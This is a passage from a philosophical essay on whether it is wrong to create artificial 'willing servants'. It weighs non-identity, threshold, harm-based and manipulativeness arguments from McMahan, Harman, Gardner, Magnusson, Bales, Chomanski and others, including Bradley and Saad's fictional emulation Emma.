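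Jeff McMahan's 1997 essay *Wrongful Life*, which shares its title with Archard's, contains a closer parallel. He imagines a couple, both specialists in genetic engineering, who alter a sperm so that their child will have a moderately severe cognitive disability, perhaps because they would prefer a child who will never want, or be able, to live independently of them. The child has a life worth living and is a different individual from the one they would otherwise have had. The parents have not harmed themselves either, since they got what they wanted. McMahan says that most of us still have a strong sense that they have done something objectionable.

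Suppose also that the parents look after the child devotedly and never override anything it wants. Later mistreatment then can't explain our disapproval. But we may disapprove because they could have had a child without the disability and chose the worse of two possible lives. To remove that explanation, suppose that any child of theirs would have the disability. Most people would not object if the parents went ahead because they wanted a child to love, but many would still be uneasy if they did so because they wanted someone who would never leave them. The child's condition is the same either way, so the unease must be about the parents' reason for creating it. This gives some support to Bales's view that makers can disrespect a being by designing it for their own purposes, but much less to the claim that the being's lack of independence is itself a strong reason against creating it.

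### From duties of treatment to a reason against creation

Kavka's case doesn't show that impaired autonomy counts against creation in its own right. But it suggests an argument that uses only duties owed to beings that exist, which the objector already accepts:

1. Once a being exists, its creators will have duties to it.
2. The creators can foresee that they will violate some of these duties.
3. If they do not create the being, they will not violate any duty to it.
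4. So its creators have a reason not to create it.

We reason this way about other duties we can choose whether to take on. A man who knows he will never repay a loan has a strong reason not to borrow the money. He owes the lender nothing until he borrows, but his future debt already bears on his decision. The argument relies on a conditional reason to ensure that a being has some good if it exists, which the creators can also satisfy by not creating the being.

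McMahan points out that reasons against creating people are peculiar. If someone's life would contain more bad than good, we have a reason not to create them because doing so would be bad for an actual person, but if we act on that reason, we spare no actual person. Most people still think it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer, so they can't dismiss the bridging argument just because refraining from creation benefits nobody.

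The argument also meets Kazez's requirements fairly well. It does not imply that parents must have the best-off child possible, or that anyone must have children, since people without children violate no duties to them. It implies that Kavka's couple act wrongly because they help to enslave their son. It does not count against enslaved parents in the same way, because other people commit the wrongs these parents foresee. Extending the argument to wrongs by others would explain Kazez's view of the visitors. It would also give enslaved parents a reason not to have children, but their right to have a family could outweigh that reason.

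Someone might reject premise 1 by arguing that a being owes its creators its existence, so they cannot wrong it as long as its life is good overall. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, discuss this as the objection from existential debt. They imagine that you spend $1,000 to build a robot with a humanlike mind and $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, you decide to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot protests that you can't kill it for a magazine, and you reply that it should be grateful for the time it has had. You could compare yourself to a rancher who gives a steer a happy life and then kills it for meat, since the steer would never have existed if the rancher had not planned to kill it.

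Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure how well this defence works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot, which they think is closer to a human child. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather have a boat than the expense of raising him. They can't easily find anyone else to care for him, so they kill him painlessly. The parents argue that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, so he has nothing to resent. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this odious. They say that even if the boy in some sense owes his parents his existence, it is "not a callable debt".

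This is a good defence of premise 1. The parents' argument describes the conditions on which they were willing to have a child, but their son never agreed to those conditions, and his parents cannot remove his claim to go on living by deciding in advance not to honour it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think creating someone adds to what we owe them. They compare a creator's duties to those of a parent or a god, and hold that a creator must support the being or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life.

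However, Ana and Vijay's main wrong is killing their son. The example would count against conceiving him only if they had known beforehand that they would kill him. If they had planned from the start to kill him when he was nine, the bridging argument would have given them a very strong reason not to conceive him.

Ana and Vijay ought not to kill any child they have, and if they really will kill him, it is better that they don't have him. They can have both reasons, even though it may seem odd for creators to plan around their own future wrongdoing. The oddness is that they would be using their own callousness as a reason to stay childless when they could and should raise their son properly. This difficulty doesn't arise for Kavka's couple, because after the birth they can no longer keep their son out of slavery.

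The creation objection therefore needs a qualification. If makers would later violate a being's autonomy by enslaving or coercing it, their duties not to do so can give them a strong reason not to create it. The objector can accept this and still defend makers who will treat the being as they should.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad use this kind of argument about artificial minds in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match human ones, so that it does not endanger people. Their example, Emma, is a whole-brain emulation, a computer system that copies the causal structure of a brain. In 2080 a fictional company, OpenMind, builds her from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, after emulating flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. She starts out as an average of these brains and barely functions. After the equivalent of several million biological years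 of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis. She needs about another million years' worth of trial and error to think coherently.

At that point, Emma is capable enough that safety rules require OpenMind to test her for dangerous behaviour, which the company does by secretly putting her in virtual situations. Bradley and Saad also describe confinement, surveillance and changes to her goals, all of which resemble existing or foreseeable safety methods. They argue that aligning a system like Emma is likely to involve serious wrongs, such as systematically deceiving it, making it suffer or destroying it. They infer a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and say we should delay until we have resolved these problems.

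If Bradley and Saad are right about what alignment would involve, the bridging argument gives OpenMind a strong reason not to create Emma, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, or even unlikely. The strength of that reason comes from what the company does to her afterwards. Nobody needs to confine or deceive Bales's willing servant, or change its goals, to make it work. If its makers also support it and do not destroy it when it becomes inconvenient, they need not commit any of the wrongs in Emma's story. The bridging argument then gives them no reason not to create it, unless they will fail to fulfil some other duty to it.

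Real makers who aim to create a willing servant could not stipulate that they had succeeded. They might create one that resents its work or only pretends to be willing. To find out, they might have to watch it secretly or deceive it, as OpenMind does with Emma. Bradley and Saad also assume that we can wrong someone by taking an undue risk with them, even if no harm results. The bridging argument can therefore apply to makers who are likely, but not certain, to mistreat what they create. But this gives no special reason against creating willing servants, because makers would presumably want to watch a being with independent aims at least as closely.

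### When the being begins to exist

Emma's case also raises a question about timing, since her makers shape her mind over a long period. A willing servant may need training too. Butlin and Lappas point out that training is part of how an AI system comes to exist. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, they consider whether it is like brainwashing or like educating a child.

Both comparisons assume that there is already someone to brainwash or educate. If there is nobody yet, training is more like the growth of an embryo. To know which description is right, we would need to know what it takes for an individual that matters morally to exist, and when in training the system meets that requirement.

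We can adapt McMahan's view about when humans begin to exist. He believes each of us began to exist when the fetal brain developed the capacity for consciousness. Before that, there was an organism, but not yet the individual it would give rise to. He applies this to a negligent doctor who prescribes a pregnant woman a drug that damages the fetus's brain. If she takes it in the eighth month, it injures a child who already exists. If she takes it early on, he thinks it may instead cause her to have a different child from the one she would otherwise have had. McMahan calls the first kind of change identity-preserving and the second identity-determining.

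If artificial beings also begin to exist when they become capable of consciousness, makers who instil a desire to serve before that point help determine who will exist, while makers who instil it later alter a being who already exists. A theory that based moral status on personhood might place the being's beginning later. Identifying that beginning would require an accepted theory of consciousness or personhood and a way to apply it to a system partway through training. Butlin and Lappas describe widespread uncertainty and disagreement about consciousness, including about how theories of consciousness apply to AI.

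A being might also become conscious before it wants anything in particular. Bradley and Saad say it would be a stretch to credit Emma with beliefs or desires at the start, though her similarity to a human brain suggests that she may be capable of consciousness. Suppose she is, and OpenMind now gives her a desire to serve. Unlike the dean in Beth's case, the company doesn't erase any earlier values. But Emma already exists, and the company could have given her other desires, so it leaves her with less autonomy than she could have had. The objector can no longer say that her only alternative was never to exist. Her position is like that of a girl whose parents raise her from infancy to defer in everything.

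Makers who shape an existing but still unformed mind cannot use the non-identity problem as a defence, even if nothing in that mind resists them. Whether the being had earlier desires is therefore the wrong test for the creation objection.

This makes a great deal depend on when a being begins to exist, and that boundary may not be sharp. Two companies could use the same training to instil the same desires, one just before the being begins to exist and the other just after. The first company would have created a servile being, while the second would have deprived an existing being of a freer life. McMahan sees the same problem in the human case. He finds it strange that damage just before a certain moment should determine who comes to exist, while the same damage just after it preserves the individual's identity. He suggests that near the boundary there may be no fact about whether the damaged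 individual would have been the same person without the damage. He also thinks minor changes preserve identity even before someone exists. For example, an embryo altered to have blue eyes instead of brown would surely become the same person. Changes that profoundly affect psychology are more likely to produce someone else, but he has no exact criterion.

If there is no fact about a servant trained near the boundary, there is also no fact about whether its makers deprived it of anything. The objector could accept this, but it makes the non-identity defence look fragile, because it is hard to believe that the seriousness of what the makers did depends on a few steps of training when the resulting servants are indistinguishable.

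A company could finish training a model and then run thousands of instances of it. If each instance is a separate being, as on the virtual-instance view, the company has created each servant from scratch, with its desires already in place. Any beings that existed during training would have to be considered separately. If the individual is instead something that lasts through training, such as a particular piece of hardware, the company may have altered one being many times.

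### What makers owe a willing servant that already exists

Suppose the creation objection succeeds and someone makes a willing servant without altering any existing being. The maker must then decide how to treat it. Respecting a person's autonomy usually means letting them act on their own desires. By that standard, the maker should let the servant go on serving, and Petersen would say that stopping it wrongs it. But if the servant's desires impair its autonomy, deferring to them leaves the impairment in place. The maker could instead help the servant acquire other interests, but that would mean altering the desires of an existing being.

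But not all alteration is wrong. Unlike the dean with Beth, a teacher who introduces a child to astronomy does not override the child's values or bypass its judgement. The servant's makers could likewise let it encounter music or mathematics and see whether anything appealed to it, rather than install a love of music overnight. They would not have to remove its desire to serve. If it acquired wider interests, that desire would become one part of a richer mental life, as our desires for food and warmth, which we cannot shed, are part of ours.

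The servant's response would depend on what it wants. One that wants whatever its master wants would readily agree to take up other interests, such as astronomy, if its master wished it to. At first, it would study astronomy only because its master wanted it to, which is also why it vacuums. It would become more independent only if it began to care about astronomy for its own sake. Petersen's laundry-lover, which doesn't care what its owner wants, might refuse because astronomy would take time away from the washing. Pressing it further would override its will for the sake of its autonomy.

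Developing new interests may also make the servant less happy. A servant with no contrary desires never feels torn, but one that comes to love astronomy may start to resent vacuuming. Someone who cares only about the servant's happiness might therefore leave it as it is. But if a girl had been raised to defer in everything, most people would not advise her relatives to leave her as she is, even if she were cheerful. They would probably encourage her to find things she liked for herself, while letting her decide how far to go.

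The argument from nonexistence does not help the makers here. Before they created the servant, its only alternative was not to exist, but now it may be able to exist with or without wider interests. If so, the makers can give this same being more autonomy. A stranger might have no duty to do so, but Schwitzgebel and Garza's view that creators owe special duties to what they create makes it harder for the makers to deny that they have one. They could reply that a servant with very different interests would be a different individual, so widening its desires would replace it. That might be true of a sudden and complete change, but people often acquire new interests gradually without ceasing to exist.

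If makers have a duty to offer the servant wider interests, the bridging argument applies to willing servitude after all. Makers who intend to keep the servant exactly as it is, because they want its undivided labour, can foresee that they will violate this duty. They therefore have an autonomy-based reason not to create it. The strength of that reason depends on the strength of the duty, and someone who thinks we should simply honour the servant's desires will deny that the duty exists.

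Makers who accept the duty might hope to satisfy it by making the offer and letting the servant decline. That would be reasonable if the servant could take an interest in something other than service. But if the makers had designed it so that only service could ever appeal to it, they would be making an offer they knew it could not accept.

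## Judging a life by a standard instead of an alternative

Suppose the makers will fulfil every duty they have to the willing servant once it exists, and that they could not have made anyone else instead. An opponent can still say that nobody should have to live such a life, whatever the alternatives were. On a threshold account, a creator can wrong or harm a being by giving it a life below some standard, even if that being could never have reached the standard.

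The creation objector cannot reject all thresholds, because the narrower principle already sets one at the point where a life has as much bad in it as good. Magnusson (2019) similarly argues in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* that if children are entitled only to lives worth living, a child with such a life has no complaint because it has everything it is entitled to. This explanation doesn't depend on the fact that the child would otherwise not have existed. So the dispute is about where the threshold should be and what it should measure.

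### The goods that flourishing requires

Bales links Kavka's slave child with the servant using a standard from a 1999 article by Doran Smolkin. As Bales summarises it, someone who creates a being wrongs it if its life will lack some of the central goods that flourishing requires, and Smolkin suggests that autonomy is one of them.

Smolkin had defended a version of this view in his doctoral dissertation, *The Non-Identity Problem* (1992), where he argues that we infringe future people's rights when the acts that create them leave them unable to flourish in some stage of life. Someone with a wretched childhood followed by sixty good years could therefore have a complaint. But he holds that infringing a right makes an act prima facie wrong, not necessarily wrong all things considered, so even on his view a shortfall does not settle whether to create someone.

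Servant S, in the earlier example, had an autonomy of 5. Suppose that a being with a mind like S's needs at least 40 to flourish. S then falls short by 35, and we can work that out without knowing what else its makers could have done. The shortfall is the same whether they would otherwise have made nobody or being I, with its autonomy of 80. If their only other design was a servant with an autonomy of 3, S would compare favourably but still fall short by 35. The verdict also doesn't depend on whether S itself could have had different desires, so we can reach it without settling what makes an artificial system the individual it is.

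A threshold also avoids a problem with the autonomy version of Parfit's principle Q. Under that principle, being I became the worse choice as soon as the makers could produce someone with an autonomy of 95. With a threshold of 40, being I has no complaint, no matter how autonomous its replacement would have been.

Bales makes two changes to Smolkin's account. Smolkin was concerned with goods that humans typically need, but an artificial being might not need them. Bales holds that some goods, including autonomy, are constitutively necessary for the flourishing of any complex agent with moral status: they are part of what flourishing is. Humans need sleep, by contrast, because of how their bodies work, and a creature that never tired would lose nothing by going without it.

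The other change is that a creator wrongs a being in this way only if the creator is responsible for the missing good, which is the condition he used to excuse enslaved parents. Makers who chose all of a servant's desires are clearly responsible for the good it lacks.

### Rights to a minimum

Smolkin's account concerns rights, while other philosophers who judge a life without comparing it to an alternative appeal to harm. The difference matters because someone can have a complaint without being harmed, as some broken promises show.

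Magnusson defends a child's right to minimally decent conditions, by which he means health, nutrition, shelter, protection from neglect and abuse, and adequate parental care. Critics such as Boonin suspect that philosophers invented this kind of right to solve the non-identity problem. Magnusson replies that it follows from rights nobody invented for that purpose. Existing children have a right to these things, so future children have a right to be born into conditions in which someone can provide them.

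This works well for food and shelter, because few people doubt that an existing child has a right to them. For the servant, we first have to say what right to autonomy it has once it exists. Its makers can easily respect a right against coercion and deception, so to derive a threshold for autonomy we need a right to some positive amount of self-governance. People who think we should simply honour the servant's desires deny that it has such a right. Anyone who thinks its makers must offer it wider interests already accepts most of what the derivation requires.

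A general minimum may not include autonomy. Magnusson reports that Bonnie Steinbock sets the minimum at a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships with others. S could have all of these. David Archard instead asks whether a child could enjoy a significant number of the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. S might do quite well on that test too, since nobody stops it from thinking or speaking freely, although most of its thoughts concern its master.

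The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* groups the ways philosophers set thresholds as egalitarian, prioritarian and sufficientarian. An egalitarian might give S a claim to as much autonomy as others have, perhaps as much as its makers have. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to those with least, could be very concerned about S without setting a threshold. A sufficientarian would give S a claim to enough autonomy. The figure of 40 fits this view best, but a sufficientarian still has to explain what S's autonomy must be enough for.

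Joel Feinberg's right to an open future comes closer to describing what the servant lacks. In a 1980 essay, he argued that adults must hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child can use them. A baby cannot yet walk down the street, but cutting off its legs would already violate its right to do so later. Likewise, parents who close off most of a child's options before it grows up can violate its right to choose how to live.

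The servant, S, can leave whenever it likes, but its makers have ensured that it will never care about anything it could leave for. A defender of Feinberg's right to an open future could say that this closes S's future more securely than a locked door would. But we hold something in trust for a child who would otherwise come to have it, and S was never going to have other interests. Feinberg noticed a related puzzle in human upbringing, where parents help to form the adult whose choices they are supposed to keep open. He answered that a newborn already has a temperament and potential talents of its own, which a good upbringing can develop. The makers cannot do this for S, because it has no temperament except the one they give it. So the right to an open future counts against them only if a being can have a claim to options it was never going to have, which is again a claim to a minimum.

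Velleman believes that comparing possible lives was a mistake from the beginning. In *Persons in Prospect* (2008), he imagines a nuclear war in 2150 that happens because we kept our weapons. Most of the victims would also have been born if we had banned the weapons in 2015, so this is not a non-identity case. Velleman still denies that we have harmed them in the way that matters.

Velleman's reason comes from a theory of survival. He thinks we care specially about our past and future selves because memories and intentions carry information between them and us, which lets each of us think of an earlier or later self as "me" without specifying who that is. No information passes between a person in one possible history and the same person in another. If Velleman is right, proving that S itself could have had other desires would not help the critic of servitude. The critic would have to rely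 instead on what creators owe to whomever they create, which Velleman thinks includes good enough circumstances.

That is hard to accept in full. A child whom a doctor deafened as an embryo seems to have good reason to care that it could have heard. But Velleman also makes a point that does not depend on his theory of survival. According to Magnusson, he thinks that having no immediate reason to end a life hardly justifies starting it. David Benatar gives the example of a missing limb. Most people think a life without a limb is well worth continuing, but many of them also think it better not to create someone who will lack one. Tim Bayne replies that perhaps starting such a life is not so bad either, and Magnusson admits that not everyone shares Benatar's intuition. But if the standard for starting a life is higher than the standard for continuing one, S's contentment with its life does not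 show that its makers met the higher standard.

### A right no one could have honoured

One objection to Archard's argument is that a right protects no one if its holder could never have enjoyed it. Parfit raised the same difficulty for all such rights, because the child could not have had its right fulfilled.

Magnusson answers, following Woodward, that the wrong is creating someone whose rights you know you cannot fulfil. He compares it to making a promise you know you cannot keep. Suppose a man promises to help a friend paint her house, then doesn't turn up because he is hungover. In another version, he promises even though he knows his heart condition rules out physical work. He isn't to blame for his heart condition, but he still wrongs his friend, and he could have avoided this by not promising.

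The comparison shows that a claim can count against the act that creates it, but it shows less about how strongly. A false promise usually leaves the friend worse off, because she buys paint and turns down other help. If she would have painted the house alone anyway and enjoyed it, she may have little to complain about. S is more like this friend than the one left with half a house to paint, since it loses nothing by its makers' failure.

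An objection related to Parfit's compares creating the servant to emergency surgery. If a surgeon amputates your trapped arm because you would otherwise die, you have no legitimate complaint, even though you never consented, and the servant may have none either. Magnusson replies, much as Shiffrin would, that the surgeon rescues someone and a creator does not. He adds that creators put the child in its position themselves, and compares them to a surgeon who deliberately crashed into your car so that he could operate.

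The second reply assumes too much, because the reckless surgeon leaves you much worse off than you would have been, whereas S did not exist before its makers acted. The first reply is better, but it only rules out a justification the makers might have offered, and they need that justification only if they have violated a right.

Some critics also doubt that a child can have a right before anyone knows which child it will be. Magnusson replies that people hold rights because of the kind of creature they are and their relations to others. The airline that refused to sell Smith a ticket, for example, would have violated the rights of any other citizen it treated the same way. Magnusson borrows this idea from Rahul Kumar, who gives it a much larger role.

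Kumar is a contractualist, so he thinks that right and wrong depend on principles nobody could reasonably reject. *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (Boonin 2019) examines his treatment of Wilma, who conceives Pebbles immediately when she could have waited and had Rocks instead. In this version, Pebbles is blind. Kumar thinks that "Wilma's child", whoever that turns out to be, has a right that Wilma give proper weight to the child's vital interests when she decides when to conceive, and that she gave them too little.

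Boonin argues that Kumar faces a trilemma about who "Wilma's child" is. If the phrase means whichever particular child Wilma has, then Pebbles holds the right, but Wilma has not neglected Pebbles's interests, because she made things as good for Pebbles as she could. The phrase might instead mean a position that either child could fill. Wilma did fill that position with a child who was worse off, but a position has no desires or interests and cannot hold rights. Kumar could combine these readings by saying that Pebbles has a right concerning how Wilma fills the position, but Boonin finds this ad hoc. Bob may have a right that Sue, a stranger, not read his emails, but he has no right that she not read the emails of whoever else happens to be a stranger to her. Boonin adds that Pebbles would presumably waive such a right anyway.

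The second and third parts of this argument are persuasive, but the first needs more support. Boonin assumes that Wilma gives Pebbles's interests enough weight if she does the best she can for Pebbles. A defender of thresholds will say that doing your best may not be enough if you knew before creating someone that they would still lack something they needed. Kumar could give this reply, and he would have to if the makers could create only S or nobody, since they could not then have filled the position with anyone better. But he would have to say how much is enough, and the right he describes would become a right to a minimum, like Magnusson's.

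### Harm without the usual comparison

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) measures harm against life in a healthy bodily state, meaning the normal healthy state for the species. A deformity therefore harms a baby even if the baby's genes made it inevitable.

Harman's list of bad states does not include servility, but she offers it only as a sufficient condition for harm. She extends it to the emotional damage children suffer from inadequate parenting, and a critic of servitude could extend it to servility. This would strengthen the critic's case considerably, because Harman thinks reasons against harming are much weightier than reasons to benefit.

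Harman illustrates this with a policy on radioactive waste that will cause deformities and early deaths from cancer, but will also change who is born. The victims will have many good things in their lives, and Harman counts these as reasons for the policy. But under a safer policy, other people would have similar benefits without the harms. The benefits roughly cancel, which leaves the grave harms of the dangerous policy to be weighed against the inconvenience of the safer one. In another version, the dangerous policy also leads to a larger population, so the benefits no longer cancel. Harman still condemns it, because the extra benefits do not justify the harms.

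Harman thinks that creating someone who will suffer harm can be permissible if the alternative is tragic, as the end of the human race would be. It can also be permissible if the harms are not so serious and anyone else we created would suffer similar ones. It is not tragic for a company to go without a willing servant. So if servility is a serious harm, her account implies a strong reason against creating S, even when the alternative is to create nobody.

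Gardner (2015), in *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, doubts that a list of bad states can give a complete account of harm. A stroke that leaves a brilliant physicist with average intelligence harms him, though average intelligence is not a bad state. A doctor who gives a blind man dim vision does not harm him, though dim vision is a disability. A threshold for autonomy has the same limits. If the threshold is 40, manipulation that lowers a person's autonomy from 90 to 60 still harms that person, while raising S's autonomy from 5 to 20 does S no harm, even though S remains below the threshold.

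On Gardner's existence account of harm, a state of affairs is a harm for someone if it involves a condition in which they can be intrinsically better or worse off, and they would be better off in that respect if they existed and the state did not obtain. An act harms them if it causes such a state. In her example, Barbara screens embryos and deliberately implants one that has a gene for poor health. That embryo becomes her son Billy, who would never have existed if she had not chosen an embryo with that gene. Gardner thinks this is irrelevant to whether his poor health harms him. If he existed without it, perhaps because gene therapy had cured him after birth, he would be better off. So his poor health is a harm, and Barbara harmed him by causing it.

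For the servant, the counterpart of gene therapy would be gradually developing other interests. If S could come to love astronomy for its own sake and still be S, then its servility may harm it, provided that autonomy is part of its wellbeing. But if its desires make it the individual it is, S cannot exist without being servile, so there is no better life it could have had to compare with its actual one.

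Gardner's account sets no fixed threshold for harm, and she recognizes that it might count almost any limitation as a harm, including a lack of telekinesis. She responds that, other things being equal, the reason against harming someone is weaker the more inevitable the harm is, and that a harm is more inevitable the more the world would have to differ for it not to occur. A mole-rat could see only in a world with extraordinary genetic engineering, so on her view we have far less reason to avoid creating a blind mole-rat than to avoid creating a blind child. Gardner accepts that Barbara's act is less objectionable than that of Alice, who takes a drug during pregnancy that gives her son the same poor health.

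This is close to what the cautious creation objector says about the servant. The principle also has the awkward consequence that the more firmly the makers fix S's devotion, the weaker the reason against creating S, because the world would have to be more different for S to exist without that devotion. Gardner says that other features can affect the strength of the reason, and she could add that making a harm harder to escape does not excuse the makers. Without some such addition, her account implies that S is harmed but that this gives only a weak reason against creating S.

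Boonin thinks harm in Gardner's sense has no moral importance. If Wilma had blinded Pebbles after birth, Pebbles could resent it and demand an apology. On Gardner's account, Pebbles can say only that Wilma did the best for her that anyone could, but that she would be better off in a world Wilma could not have brought about. Boonin sees no grounds for resentment in that. He is willing to accept Gardner's definition for the sake of argument and rely on a revised premise that an act wrongs nobody unless it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

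Boonin adds that Gardner's account implies far too many harms. It implies that Mort's parents harmed him by conceiving him, because he is mortal and would be better off immortal, and that all parents harm their children in the same way. Gardner can answer that the reason against causing such harms is extremely weak. She has more trouble with Betty, who can have only blind children and slightly prefers to have a child. Boonin finds the claim that Betty acts wrongly by having a child much less plausible than the claim that Wilma does not act wrongly.

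His revised premise cannot be true in general, because the husband who changes his wife's order may wrong her without leaving her worse off. Boonin's own article contains another counterexample, in which a police officer steals $5,000 from you when he would otherwise have done $8,000 of damage. Boonin denies that the officer harms you by choosing the smaller loss, but agrees that the officer had no right to take the money. Still, Boonin is right that calling servility a harm in Gardner's sense does not explain why S's makers should be sorry.

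### Whether the servant needs what humans need

A standard drawn from human life may not fit a being with other desires. Bales takes seriously the possibility that autonomy might matter for us only because of something in human psychology or culture, or that artificial beings might need different things to be autonomous. He doubts it, because he thinks a certain form of agency calls for respect, whoever has it. He also says that artificial servants, unlike a distant alien civilisation that we merely observed, would live in human society, where human values have some relevance.

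Living among humans seems a poor reason to apply human standards of flourishing. Dogs also live among humans, and we don't judge their lives by those standards. The appeal to agency is stronger, but it may show only how others should treat a being that can reason and plan. Smolkin's account depends on a claim about what makes that being's own life go well.

The species standard works no better, because S may belong to no species, or to a new kind whose members are all servile. If that kind set the standard, its makers could ensure that S counted as perfectly healthy by making more servants like it. Gardner raises a similar difficulty with a series of engineered embryos that runs by small steps from human to goat. An embryo near the middle may have no definite species. If there is a sharp boundary, two almost identical animals will fall on opposite sides of it, and only one of them will have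 a complaint.

In his dissertation, Smolkin suggested a different source for the standard: earlier people's own idea of a flourishing life. He argued that they should do what they can to ensure that later people can lead such lives. This prevents us from excusing a bad life on the grounds that the person living it knows nothing better. But a maker who sincerely believed that a life of devoted service was the best kind could create S with a clear conscience.

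A more promising standard would depend on the being's own capacities. S can weigh reasons and make long plans about as well as a human can, but it has only other people's ends to plan for. On this view, S needs an autonomy of 40 because of what its mind can do, and a dolphin needs much less. But makers could then lower the threshold by making their servant less intelligent. Bales would permit that if it left the servant without moral status. It is harder to accept if the servant still matters morally, because the makers would have met the standard by limiting its mind.

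### Whether joy can make up for the missing good

S has a welfare of 60 and an autonomy of 5. Suppose first that the standard applies to its life as a whole, that welfare and autonomy count equally, and that a decent life needs 100 points. S has 65 and falls short, but it would meet the standard if its makers could raise its welfare to 95. Suppose instead that autonomy has its own minimum of 40. S would then fall short however high its welfare was.

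Bales needs the separate minimum, and he gets it from his claim that autonomy is constitutively necessary for flourishing. If flourishing includes autonomy, a being without enough of it does not flourish, however happy it is. But this may not show that its life falls short of the minimum, because the objector can agree that S does not flourish and still say that a joyful life of another kind is good enough.

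Harman describes a man whom the Nazis imprisoned in a concentration camp. The experience deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall, and he does not wish it had never happened. The Nazis still wronged him terribly, so benefits can be larger than a harm without justifying it. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) likewise think someone can wrong people who are glad to exist.

Both points are sound, and they answer anyone who thinks S's joy cancels a wrong. But we already know the Nazis wronged their prisoner, because we know what they did to him. In S's case, the critic still has to show that there was a wrong.

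We might test the value of autonomy by imagining a pill that would make someone joyfully devoted to another person's wishes for life. Most people would refuse it, even if it promised them far more happiness, which suggests that they value their autonomy more than the extra happiness. However, taking the pill would also mean giving up their friends, work and plans, and S has none to give up.

### From a shortfall to a strong reason

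Even if S falls below a well-founded standard and no joy can make up for the shortfall, this shows only that S's life would be deficient. To draw a conclusion about creating S, we need a conditional reason, which is a reason for its makers to ensure that if S exists, it has an autonomy of at least 40. Not creating S would satisfy this reason, so low autonomy can count against creating S even though not creating it gives no one more autonomy.

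But a conditional reason may be weak. The reason not to create someone who will live in agony has the same form as the reason not to create someone who will be blind, yet few people think they are equally strong. Betty only slightly prefers to have a child. If Boonin is right that she still does nothing wrong, the child's blindness gives her little reason to remain childless. Harman is less permissive about Patty, whose children would all be deaf. She says whether Patty may conceive depends on how tragic childlessness would be for her and how serious a harm deafness is. The critic of servitude has to show that a lack of autonomy is closer to agony than to blindness or deafness. Bales's claim that any complex agent needs autonomy to flourish would help, since nobody thinks every complex agent needs to see or hear.

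Suppose there is no designer, only a couple with a rare condition that means any child of theirs will be healthy, clever and cheerful but will only ever want what the people around it want. They would love the child and protect it from anyone who might exploit it, but they want a child only mildly. The child would have an autonomy of 5. If the shortfall alone gives S's makers a strong reason not to create S, this couple have an equally strong reason not to conceive. They plausibly have some reason not to, and a stronger one than Betty has. It is much less plausible that they would wrong the child as seriously as a company would wrong someone it deliberately designed to be like this.

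Bales can explain the difference, because the couple are not responsible for the condition and the company is. Magnusson would reject that explanation. The man who promises to paint a house is not responsible for his weak heart, and Magnusson thinks parents who knowingly create a child below the line wrong it even if a disorder causes the impairment. On his view, the couple and the company commit the same kind of wrong. Bales thinks the child's lack of autonomy is not enough to make creating it a wrong, so on his view the company's reason against creating S depends partly on its own role in making S servile.

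## Disrespect and manipulation by the creator

If it matters who made the servant servile, a critic could object to what its makers do and why, rather than to what the servant has lost or lacks. Someone who spreads a malicious rumour acts badly even if nobody believes it. We can see this without comparing anyone's life to a baseline or threshold, and an objection to the makers' attitude would not need that comparison either.

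### Chomanski's charge of manipulativeness

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski made this kind of objection in 2019, in an article arguing against Petersen's view. He discusses artificial beings with human-level intelligence, a moral character and their own conception of the good, whose makers program them to want to serve humans above almost everything else. He concedes that such servants might benefit society overall, drawing on economists' arguments about the benefits of immigration. He also concedes that they might be fully autonomous on some theories, provided they can reflect on their desires and possibly change them. A history-sensitive theory like Mele's might imply that they are not autonomous, but his argument does not depend on one. It goes roughly as follows:

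1. The makers give the servant such a strong desire to serve that it will find it almost psychologically impossible to choose another way of life.
2. They therefore treat the choice of its way of life as theirs to make, leave it with about one realistic option, and disregard its own capacity to respond to reasons.
3. To be willing to arrange someone else's choices to this extent is manipulative.
4. Manipulativeness is a vice, and it is wrong to act in a way that expresses it.

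Chomanski takes his idea of manipulativeness from Marcia Baron, who develops it from Aristotle. Baron thinks a virtuous person knows how much to steer other people, which people to steer, and towards what ends. A manipulative person is too ready to steer them. Someone can have this vice without manipulating anybody. If an advertiser hides subliminal messages in a film and the projector breaks before the audience arrives, he is still manipulative. So Chomanski can condemn the servant's makers even if the servant is autonomous and nobody has manipulated it.

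It is hard to say when steering becomes excessive. Chomanski thinks it would still be manipulative to build a being that would choose servitude in 80 cases out of 100, but he admits that any exact threshold may be arbitrary. A maker who ensures that a being will not enjoy cruelty also chooses some of its desires in advance. Baron allows that preventing serious harm can justify manipulativeness, though she thinks it remains objectionable. But a maker who leaves out a taste for cruelty seems to have nothing to regret. Makers could avoid steering by choosing desires at random, but they would then risk creating someone cruel or miserable, which is hardly more virtuous. So whether a maker is manipulative in choosing a being's desires must also depend on how narrow the choice is, or whom it is meant to benefit.

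Chomanski reports that many of his students do not share his reaction and firmly support designing servile AI when he first presents the problem to them.

### Immoral but legal

Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that the state should generally not criminalize building artificial servants, even if building them is immoral. He describes wrongs that resemble making a servant and asks whether a private citizen could rightly respond by kidnapping the wrongdoer and locking him up. If not, he thinks criminal punishment would also be excessive, because it uses the same kind of force.

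Chomanski considers a professor who wants an intellectual heir and steers a trusting student into philosophy by concealing other careers that would suit her just as well. Chomanski thinks this is wrong but does not warrant prison. In a second case, the professor slips a mind-control pill into her water, and a violent response may seem justified. Chomanski thinks this case is a poor analogy for making a servant, because the pill overrides capacities the student already has. He prefers a third case, in which a new student has no idea what career she wants and the professor gradually instils values that will lead her to graduate school. Chomanski again thinks the professor acts wrongly but does not deserve prison.

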